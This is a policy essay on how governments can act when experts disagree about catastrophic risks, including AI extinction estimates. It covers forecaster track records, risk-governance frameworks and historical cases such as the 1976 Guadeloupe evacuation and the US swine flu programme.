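Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

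The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, as recently as that summer, top forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%.

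Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment, as Todd acknowledges. This supports the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly even when the technology changes quickly.

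A government might want to weight the tournament's two groups by their records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
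| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Bayesian model averaging, the method Jackson and colleagues suggest, multiplies each group's starting weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If the four results were independent, the experts would get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But all four depend largely on how fast language models improve, and if they count as one result, the experts get only about three times the weight. With equal weights, the linear pool of the groups' medians for extinction is 1.7%. It rises to 2.3% if the experts get three times the weight, and to 3.0% if they get 65 times. Either increase takes the pool above 2%, so a government with that threshold would act because of results on tests in subjects such as mathematics and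 reading.

That would put too much trust in these results. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the experts were less accurate on green hydrogen and carbon capture. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters wouldn't consistently favour either optimists or pessimists.

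Accuracy in forecasting AI progress is also relevant to only part of the disagreement. In the eight-week project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If the sceptic became certain that this would happen and changed nothing else, their 0.12% risk estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. It could rise further if powerful AI also arrived sooner, leaving society less time to prepare. Forecasters with a good record on AI progress should therefore get more weight on when powerful AI will arrive, but little extra weight on whether it would try to kill people or could succeed.

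### What do the models have in common?

Climate scientists can spot related models by comparing their maps of temperature and pressure, but a single probability from an expert doesn't provide enough detail for a similar comparison. Two people who both say 20% may have reached that figure separately, or one may have persuaded the other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its members' peers would change their minds, which suggests that opinions within each group are far from independent.

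Formal models can also repeat the experts' opinions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the probability of an AI catastrophe from a chain of other probabilities, but uses illustrative values that match well-known experts' guesses. A government that averaged the paper's results with those experts' estimates would count the same guesses twice.

Because few people understand both AI and subjects such as biological weapons, Murray and colleagues explore using language models as substitute experts. Ten answers from one language model are like ten runs of one climate model, and different language models are trained on much of the same text, so their answers are not fully independent. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the approach is circular, because AI systems would help judge the dangers of AI.

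Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI gives the attacker a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. But if an AI system that can manage one step can manage them all, the chance is 50%. Averaging many models that share this assumption wouldn't correct the error.

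Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption in a model, along with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. Such a record would resemble the new climate archive's register of model components. It would show whether different models relied on the same evidence, though it couldn't reveal every blind spot they shared.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

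In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government can't justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them by citing somebody's guess.

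They add that a good track record wouldn't help, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

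This overstates the difficulty, because the test could be limited to rare events. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, about 10 of 2,000 events would happen, while the second forecaster would expect 20. If the second forecaster were right, a shortfall that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The harder problem is finding 2,000 events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the results to be relevant.

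Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek the arguments out. If governments used any of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', but the tournament's later results do little to support that preference.

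The main reply is that a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose. If it does nothing because the estimates are unreliable, it makes the same choice as a government that is sure the risk is low. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim that is itself a judgment about probabilities.

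They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable default for restrictions that are expensive and hard to undo, but it favours the optimists, just as maxmin favours the pessimists, and it rests on values rather than evidence. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Few people would object to these, but they may not be enough if the risk is 20%.

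Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate than 1%, but a government needs that precision only if its threshold for acting lies between the two. One sceptic in the eight-week project thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Which parts of the climate method carry over?

The common set of experiments is the easiest part to copy. Several teams could model the same attack on the same target, make the same assumptions about AI progress, and report the probability of the same amount of damage.

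Comparing how models rank precautions should also work for AI risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different figures for yearly damage but agree on which precaution would reduce it most. AI researchers may also agree about policy without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A government should still ask for their reasons, which might be incompatible.

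Only parts of an AI risk model can be weighted by performance. Researchers already run trials that measure how much access to an AI system helps novice hackers, and they can compare the results with a model's estimate of that effect. Such trials could justify giving one model of cyberattacks more weight than another, but not giving more weight to a forecast of extinction. Without relevant results, Bayesian model averaging leaves the weights at the values someone first chose.

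The climate panel's correction for hot models can't be applied to AI risk either, because it relied on separate physical evidence about how sensitive the climate is. The panel's treatment of ice-sheet collapse is a better guide. Analysts could report the sceptics' and the concerned group's ranges separately, with the assumptions behind each, instead of publishing a single average.

A government must also consider what a model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. A sound lower bound above the government's threshold is enough reason to act, but one below it can't show that doing nothing is safe, because the total risk could still be above the threshold.

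## How do official risk frameworks treat expert disagreement?

Officials still need a procedure for reaching a decision when no formula can combine rival estimates into a reliable number. Official risk frameworks mainly cover whom to consult, what to publish and how cautious to be, with little on averaging probabilities.

One influential framework comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit organisation in Switzerland. A team led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote it in 2005, and IRGC (2017) revised it in a shorter *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*. In August 2026, IRGC's website listed no later revision.

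Under the framework, scientists assess the danger, and researchers study what the people affected fear and value. Officials then classify the risk by what is known about it, judge whether it is acceptable, and choose how to manage it. This classification affects whom they consult and what they do.

### Four classes of risk

IRGC calls a risk simple if its causes are clear and the remedy is uncontroversial, as with car accidents and seat belts. A risk is complex if its causes are hard to trace, as when a failure spreads through a power grid, though experts can normally deal with these risks through research. It is uncertain if the data are missing or poor, as when somebody releases a new organism into the wild. It is ambiguous if people see it from conflicting perspectives.

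Renn's 2005 paper divides the fourth class into interpretive and normative ambiguity. Interpretive ambiguity means that people can legitimately read the same evidence differently or differ on what counts as harm. For example, two scientists may agree that a radio signal changes brain activity but disagree about whether the change is harmful. Normative ambiguity means that people disagree about what is tolerable, even if they expect the same consequences. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some countries began to phase out nuclear power while others kept building plants.

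IRGC gives growth hormones in cattle as an example of the fourth class, but officials could put them in any of the four. For each class, the table shows whom IRGC would have officials consult and a decision that might follow.

| Class | People consulted | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Regulators and industry specialists | Enforce the existing limit on hormone residues in meat |
| Complex | Outside scientists as well | Model people's exposure and set a new limit |
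| Uncertain | Farmers, meat companies and consumers as well | Restrict the hormones until there is better evidence |
| Ambiguous | The wider public as well | Debate whether farmers should use hormones at all |

The toxicology is the same in every row, so a lot depends on who chooses the class. IRGC accepts that most risks belong to more than one class and advises officials to go by the dominant characteristic. That is hard to identify in a lasting dispute, because experts usually disagree for two reasons at once. If the three experts at 0.1%, 1% and 20% disagree because nobody has good data, the risk is uncertain and IRGC recommends precaution. If they disagree because they interpret the same data differently, IRGC recommends discussion.

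More discussion among the experts may not help much, since the two groups who disagreed about AI barely changed their views after eight weeks of it. A public debate can help the government decide how bad a catastrophe would be and how much to spend on preventing one, but it can't show which of the three probabilities is right.

### Where the strategies come from

Renn and Andreas Klinke had developed the management strategies in a 2002 paper. A risk-based strategy relies on estimates of probability and damage. A precaution-based strategy limits exposure to the danger, keeps decisions reversible and prepares society to cope with surprises. A discourse-based strategy is meant to build trust and settle conflicts. Klinke and Renn named six types of risk after figures from Greek mythology and assigned two to each strategy.

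| Type | Description | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous damage, very low probability | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Damage known, probability largely unknown | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Neither damage nor probability known | Precaution-based |
| Pandora | Widespread and persistent effects, such as long-lasting pollutants | Precaution-based |
| Cassandra | Likely and serious, but so delayed that people ignore it | Discourse-based |
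| Medusa | Frightens the public much more than it worries experts | Discourse-based |

The three experts agree that the loss would be 100 and disagree only about its probability, which makes this a Cyclops risk. For such risks, Klinke and Renn mainly advise finding out more about the probability and preparing for emergencies. The 2005 framework shares an author with their scheme, but it would probably class the same risk as uncertain and call for precaution instead.

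### Stirling's grid

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts problems by how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each, according to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
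| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Road accidents belong under risk. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer belonged under ignorance at first, because they seemed harmless and hardly anyone had considered their effect on ozone.

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling argues that experts too often treat all four situations as risk. He wants them to give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. The three experts would then tell the government that the precaution is worth buying on one set of assumptions and a waste of money on two others. Morgan also prefers to show decision-makers the range of judgments, but Stirling wants the advice to cover experts' values and how they framed the question as well.

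Many decision theorists would reply that a person can always assign a probability. Stirling objects in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that this stretches the word "uncertainty" to cover problems that are fairly easy to handle. The two sides disagree partly because they use the same words differently.

| Situation | Decision theory | IRGC | Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
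| Nobody knows which probabilities are right | Ambiguity | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |
| People read the evidence, or define harm, differently | No single term | Interpretive ambiguity | Ambiguity |
| People disagree about what is tolerable | Different utilities | Normative ambiguity | Ambiguity |
| Nobody knows what could happen | Unawareness | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Even "risk" has more than one meaning. IRGC uses it for any uncertain consequence that matters to people, so it can refer to an "uncertain risk", a contradiction in Stirling's vocabulary. A minister who hears that a danger is "ambiguous" should therefore ask whether the experts lack reliable probabilities or the public disagrees about values, because more research might help only with the first problem.

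Stirling also claims that a definitive "science-based" decision is a contradiction in terms when people frame a problem differently. He bases this on Nobel-winning work on rational choice, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions in every case. But that result is about combining preferences, and a government can avoid the problem by setting the values itself.

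### What European food law requires

Unlike IRGC's framework, which is only advice, the European Union's food law of 2002 created legal duties for handling disagreements between organisations rather than individual experts. Article 30 required the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for differences between its opinions and those of similar bodies. If EFSA expected a difference, it had to contact the other body and make sure they shared all the relevant information. If a substantive difference remained with another EU body or a national agency, the two had to resolve it or publish a joint document "clarifying the contentious scientific issues and identifying the relevant uncertainties in the data".

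For example, in 2023 EFSA cut the amount of bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, that it considered safe to consume each day by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one, and the European Medicines Agency also objected. This was a case of interpretive ambiguity, because EFSA had relied on changes in the immune cells of mice and the critics doubted that these changes showed any harm to people. The agencies published joint documents explaining the dispute, but Article 30 contains no rule for choosing between their positions. The European Commission sided with EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on the chemical in food packaging.

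The duty to publish a joint document also did not apply to international bodies. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two agencies did not have to publish a joint explanation, although this kind of public contradiction most needed one.

Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, has since proposed changing Article 30 to give the two organisations six months to publish a joint report if they can't agree (*Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*). The official consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), dates from 1 January 2026, so anyone relying on Article 30 should check the wording there.

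### May a government follow a minority of scientists?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had to answer this question in a dispute over the same cattle hormones. Europe banned imports of hormone-treated beef in 1989, and the United States and Canada complained. WTO rules let a country choose how much protection it wants, but require it to base food-safety measures on a risk assessment.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled that a risk assessment needn't reflect only the majority view. It said that responsible governments usually follow mainstream science but may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Perez's *Precautionary Governance and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge* quotes another passage, in which the Appellate Body accepted that governments commonly act from "prudence and precaution" when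 damage to health could be irreversible.

Europe lost anyway. Its best support came from George Lucier, an American toxicologist, who estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer and that hormone-treated beef would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body objected to the estimate because it didn't come from Lucier's own research on hormone residues in meat, not because Lucier was in the minority. When it ruled on the dispute again in 2008, it added that a minority view must have "the necessary scientific and methodological rigour to be considered reputable science".

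These rulings permit a government to follow its most pessimistic credible expert but don't oblige it to. They also partly define credibility, which depends on whether the expert has done rigorous work on the specific danger, not on how far the estimate is from everyone else's. That test is easier to apply to hormone residues, which scientists can measure, than to an unprecedented catastrophe, where even the most careful expert has to extrapolate. The Appellate Body has had little chance to refine the test because in December 2019 it lost the members it needed to hear new appeals.

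### Does the classification change decisions?

The evidence for IRGC's framework is thin and consists mostly of case histories, such as that of the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in the 1970s after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and the stock had recovered by 2003. IRGC credits good science combined with attention to fishermen's concerns. But regulators also acted much faster the second time, which alone might explain the recovery, and all this happened before the framework existed.

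Consulting more people doesn't guarantee them any influence. Writing about nanotechnology in 2010, Perez reported that most commentators thought public participation had made a negligible difference to regulators' decisions. Perez still favours more participation, because the law has no agreed test of when a threat is serious enough, or the science uncertain enough, to justify precaution. On this view, deciding that is a political judgment, and the public should have a say in it.

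Plural advice has a slightly better record, though the evidence comes largely from Stirling's own experience. In 1999 Unilever paid for a study in which Stirling and colleagues asked leading science advisers to score different policies on genetically modified crops. The results showed how each adviser's ranking depended on their assumptions. Civil servants told Stirling that this would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed it. Her response suggests that officials underestimate what ministers can cope with, though it doesn't show that the study changed a policy.

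Stirling also points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons. The committee still decides by majority vote. A committee can therefore publish its disagreements and reach a clear decision, but it needs a rule for deciding when its members disagree.

In 2015, after a long argument over genetically modified crops that was never resolved, the EU let each member state restrict or ban crops authorised for the whole bloc. This is a sensible way to handle normative ambiguity when countries can act separately, but it wouldn't work for a risk such as losing an ocean current, because countries can't each choose their own probability of it.

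### Delay and manufactured doubt

The fourth class is likely to be the slowest because it involves the most people. IRGC warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which officials consult so widely that they never decide. Suppose the risk is 7.0%, as the linear pool of the three experts gives, and is spread evenly over ten years. A two-year consultation would then expose the country to an expected loss of 1.4, compared with a cost of 2 for the precaution, so it would have to improve the decision a great deal to be worth the delay.

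If officials respond to disagreement with more discussion, an industry that wants to postpone regulation can do so by paying for disagreement. In 1969 an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". By then, tobacco companies had spent years paying for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled.

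Officials can't conclude that doubt was manufactured just because a subject is controversial. *Strategic science translation in emerging science*, which examines disputed animal studies of genetically modified crops and bisphenol A, notes that interested parties' actions and real gaps in knowledge both make a subject look controversial. Officials also can't dismiss a dissenter just because a company funds them, since the dissenter may be right.

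Defenders of plural advice reply that single answers are even easier to manipulate. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges or none, but their results differed by orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that interested parties therefore have a strong incentive to choose the assumptions that give their favourite number. Setting the assumptions side by side makes such choices easier to spot. Stirling says this approach also helped supporters and critics of genetically modified crops work together on a British government review in 2003, because neither side had to win outright. The review's minutes nevertheless recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career.

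This is a good argument against trusting a single number, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. A lobby that wants the government to do nothing needs only a dispute, not a particular number. One well-publicised dissenter may be enough to make a settled question look open, whereas the lobby would have to add eight experts who all said 0% to bring the three experts' average below the 2% threshold.

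Manufactured doubt can help either side, depending on what the government does while experts disagree. If the government waits, doubt helps the industry it would regulate. If it restricts first, alarming research helps anyone who profits from the restriction, such as beef farmers who want less foreign competition. The WTO's demand for rigorous, specific evidence is a reasonable defence against both. So is requiring experts to disclose their funding and data and to defend their models to evaluators, as in the later American earthquake studies.

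A government can also reduce the reward for stalling by taking a reversible precaution before the discussion starts. The precaution's opponents then gain nothing by dragging the discussion out and have a reason to produce good evidence quickly. Its supporters might stall instead, so the government should also set a date on which the precaution will lapse unless officials renew it.

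## What happened when governments acted while experts still disagreed?

Governments have often had to act before their experts agreed. In 1976 French officials evacuated about 73,000 people from around a volcano that never produced the eruption they feared, and the United States vaccinated 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 1987 governments limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. British ministers spent years telling people that beef was safe, then had to announce that a cattle disease had probably infected humans.

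### The Guadeloupe evacuation, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. Earthquakes beneath it became more frequent from July 1975, and on 8 July 1976 an explosion left nearby towns in darkness for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an evacuation order. They had reason to be afraid, because Mount Pelée, on the nearby island of Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people in 1902.

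Experts disagreed about the cause of the explosion. If heat was only turning groundwater into steam, the volcano would probably throw out more ash and rocks without threatening the towns. If molten rock (magma) was rising, the volcano could release a burning cloud of gas and ash like Mount Pelée's.

Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris research institute IPG, thought steam was driving the activity at La Soufrière. In IPG's *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (1976), he put the probability of an eruption within several days at "almost nil". The volcano had ejected only old rock, the gases had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water coming out was rapidly becoming less acidic. His statement that there was no danger, for which he is remembered, covered only 15 to 23 July and excluded the summit. He also warned that a longer eruption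 would be much harder to interpret.

Tazieff then left for Ecuador and recommended John Tomblin, who led a seismic research unit in Trinidad, as a replacement. On 10 August, Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014, *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*). Together these give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption. Two days later, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign that magma was near the surface. If they had been certain that magma was present, Tomblin's figures would have implied a 50% chance of a large eruption.

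According to Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski (2021), in *Le politiste face aux volcans*, the scientists on the island agreed on 14 August that the situation was serious but not immediately dangerous, partly because the chemists had seen no change in the gases. But the next day Tomblin and Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, joined the observatory's director in asking for an urgent meeting with officials. The experts warned of a catastrophe and called for the evacuation of the whole danger zone. The prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered it at once, but about 2,000 people refused to leave.

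On 16 August the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tomblin's estimates did not justify that figure, even if the volcanic glass is counted as evidence of fresh magma.

In effect, the prefect let the most pessimistic credible experts decide, as maxmin expected utility recommends. France's president had asked for a policy of zero risk. The authorities fell back on precaution because they had neither a scientific consensus nor a well-founded emergency plan, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). But the prefect's choice also depended on which experts were there to advise, since the leading optimist was in South America.

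Tazieff came back at the end of August. He approved of the evacuation but denied that a cataclysm was imminent. On 30 August an explosion injured him at the summit, and the next day he said that people could safely return to work during the daytime. In September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion. The glass that had caused alarm came from an eruption in about 1530.

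In November an international committee still couldn't rule out either explanation, but it judged the immediate risk low and recommended that people go home. The evacuation officially ended in December. Nobody had died, but the evacuation had cost about $342 million, and many islanders still believe it was unnecessary.

### The quarrel between Tazieff and Allègre

By then the dispute had become a public quarrel between Tazieff and the geochemist Claude Allègre. Allègre had become IPG's director in August, and the institute removed Tazieff from his post that autumn. Allègre thought scientists should supply measurements and let the authorities decide about evacuation. Tazieff thought that measurements were always incomplete, that only people with experience of erupting volcanoes could interpret them, and that interpreting them could not be separated from advising what to do. Devès and colleagues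 see this as a real disagreement about the role of experts, as well as a struggle for power.

Allègre's division of labour has the advantage that officials answer to the public for how much risk they accept. But it works only if scientists also tell officials how reliable the measurements are. The prefect received the report of fresh glass as a firm finding, although the identification under the microscope was doubtful.

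In *What is to be forecast*, Tazieff (1979) still maintained that there had been no danger. He argued that the earthquakes, 2 to 6 km deep, showed that the rock there was solid and so couldn't be magma. He also argued that people have time to get away because volcanic catastrophes never happen at the very start of an eruption.

The second argument mattered more to the prefect, because an evacuation could wait if there was sure to be enough warning. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, put the time needed for a complete evacuation at three days. Tazieff had promised in his report at least two days between the first signs of an eruption and its most violent phase, so even if he was right, an evacuation begun at the first signs might not have finished in time.

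Beauducel and Besson also list four volcanoes, including Mount St Helens and Pinatubo, where steam explosions did lead to eruptions of magma. The magma arrived 53 to 186 days after the first explosion. These cases count against Tazieff's confidence that steam explosions were harmless, but support his view that there would be time to react. At La Soufrière, the prefect ordered the evacuation 38 days after the first explosion.

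### What the evidence supported in 1976

Hincks and colleagues later tried to work out what probabilities the evidence had justified. In 2007 they asked seven volcanologists how likely each observation would be with and without rising magma. The researchers gave the experts equal weight and put their combined answers into a Bayesian belief network, a model that infers hidden causes from observations. For the three months from 31 August 1976, it gave a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption.

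The researchers conclude that the evacuation was defensible but that some scientists' very confident statements were not. Their figures are rough, because the experts knew what had happened and couldn't set aside 30 years of later science. The researchers also accept that some of the probabilities may be too high. The calculation included the mistaken report of fresh glass, although it allowed for the possibility of error. Including the report is fair when judging officials who had no way of knowing it was wrong, but it means the 40% figure doesn't estimate how dangerous the volcano really was.

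The prefect could have justified the evacuation at a probability far below 40%. Suppose an eruption would have killed 28,000 people if nobody had left. At Tomblin's 12.5%, the evacuation would have saved 3,500 lives on average, at a cost of about $98,000 each. At 1%, the cost would have been about $1.2 million per life. Evacuating was therefore reasonable on a wide range of views, unless officials could count on enough warning to evacuate later.

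Keeping people away for months is harder to defend. The authorities had not agreed in advance what evidence they would need before letting people return, and evacuees were still waiting more than two months after Los Alamos had undermined the main evidence for magma. Scientists could have given regular estimates to help the authorities decide when people could return. On Montserrat in 1995 and 1996, volcanologists often questioned a panel of experts and processed the answers within a couple of hours.

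### The American swine flu programme, 1976

Early in 1976, 13 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with swine flu, and one died. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, which resembled the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Nobody found another outbreak anywhere in the world. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's inquiry for the US health secretary, traces how this one outbreak led to a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

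On 10 March the outside experts who advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the outbreak. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, thought a pandemic very likely but expected it to be fairly mild. Most of the others privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. They later gave the inquiry these figures, but didn't mention them at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgments and not science.

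Some of the experts may have applied the same odds separately to whether the virus would spread and whether it would be severe. If both chances were 2%, the chance of a severe pandemic was 1 in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 1 in 25. If a severe pandemic would kill a million Americans, the expected number of deaths was 400 on the first view and 40,000 on the second. The experts could have discovered a hundredfold disagreement if each had written down both probabilities.

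Officials expressed less uncertainty as the advice moved up through the government. Three days after the meeting, CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had earlier asked how probable a pandemic was, and an official had answered "unknown". He took this to mean more than zero, and thought no government could tell voters afterwards that it had ignored a risk of 2% or 5%.

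### One decision where there should have been two

Sencer's memo treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks so they could buy eggs to grow the vaccine in, but nobody had to decide that soon whether to vaccinate more than 200 million people.

Russell Alexander, a public health expert on the committee, wanted to make the vaccine and then wait. He asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile it instead of using it, and nobody answered. CDC's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work, while air travellers could spread flu across the country within days. This was a serious objection, but no one tested how quickly people could be vaccinated. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the military whether it could vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but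 nobody followed up. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have completed vaccinations in six weeks to two months if the virus had reappeared.

President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, so his staff gathered a group of them at the White House on 24 March. Alexander wasn't invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised a hand. He asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody spoke. One of the experts later regretted not having told him to wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme immediately after the meeting, with the vaccine scientists Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

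Ford had followed what looked like a consensus, but the experts agreed less than it seemed. *Reflections*, the inquiry's closing chapter, points out that an expert who expects a mild pandemic and another who thinks a severe pandemic is barely possible can both support vaccination without noticing that they disagree. The experts also had other reasons to support it. Kilbourne wanted to show the value of preventive medicine, and Salk saw a chance to educate the public and close gaps in its immunity.

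One member of the committee, Reuel Stallones, reduced the choice to four cases: a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a vaccination programme. He saw avoidable harm to public health only in the case of a pandemic without a programme. Vaccination was never the worse choice in this comparison, but only because the comparison left out side effects, cost and damage to public trust.

### No point at which to reconsider

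In June, trials showed that a single dose of the vaccine either failed to protect children or gave many of them reactions such as sore arms and fever. A dispute over who would pay for injuries delayed the first vaccinations from July to October, and by then there had still been no second outbreak. On 11 October, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after being vaccinated. Nine states suspended vaccinations, although the deaths were coincidental. Officials could have warned the public in advance that some people were bound to die of other causes soon after vaccination.

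More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when the government stopped the programme to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Mass vaccination never resumed. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, although it affected only about 1 vaccinated person in 105,000 and killed 1 in 2 million.

At those rates, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths. Even at the lowest odds above, a perfectly effective vaccine would have prevented 400 deaths on average, so immediate vaccination was not absurd. But stockpiling the vaccine would have kept much of the protection against a pandemic while avoiding almost all the side effects if none came. Britain kept a small stockpile and offered the vaccine only to people at high risk.

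The US Congress's auditors later recommended reviewing such programmes at fixed points. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed this one in June, July and December. *Reflections* answers that officials had no standard for judging the plan in these reviews, because nobody had written down which assumptions supported it or what evidence would change it. Sencer could have kept the full programme but made vaccination conditional on another outbreak of a given size. As it was, Ford knew only that a pandemic remained possible, which was as true in October as in March.

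### The Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1987

By 1985 most atmospheric scientists agreed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could release chlorine high in the atmosphere. They also agreed that chlorine could destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They were much less sure how much ozone the world would lose. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of 16.5% if emissions stayed constant. It cut that estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

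In May 1985 three British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suggested changes in air currents or the solar cycle. Researchers were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to test these explanations when governments met in Montreal in September 1987.

The negotiators got their science mainly from a large international assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published in 1986. This gave every country the same starting point. They based the treaty on the less disputed claim that continued growth in CFC use would eventually damage the ozone layer. They chose not to rely on the ozone hole, so they didn't have to settle its cause.

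That still left a wide range of possible policies. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95% in stages, while the European Community, home to several large producers, preferred little more than a cap. The countries compromised on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, without using an official probability to choose between the two positions.

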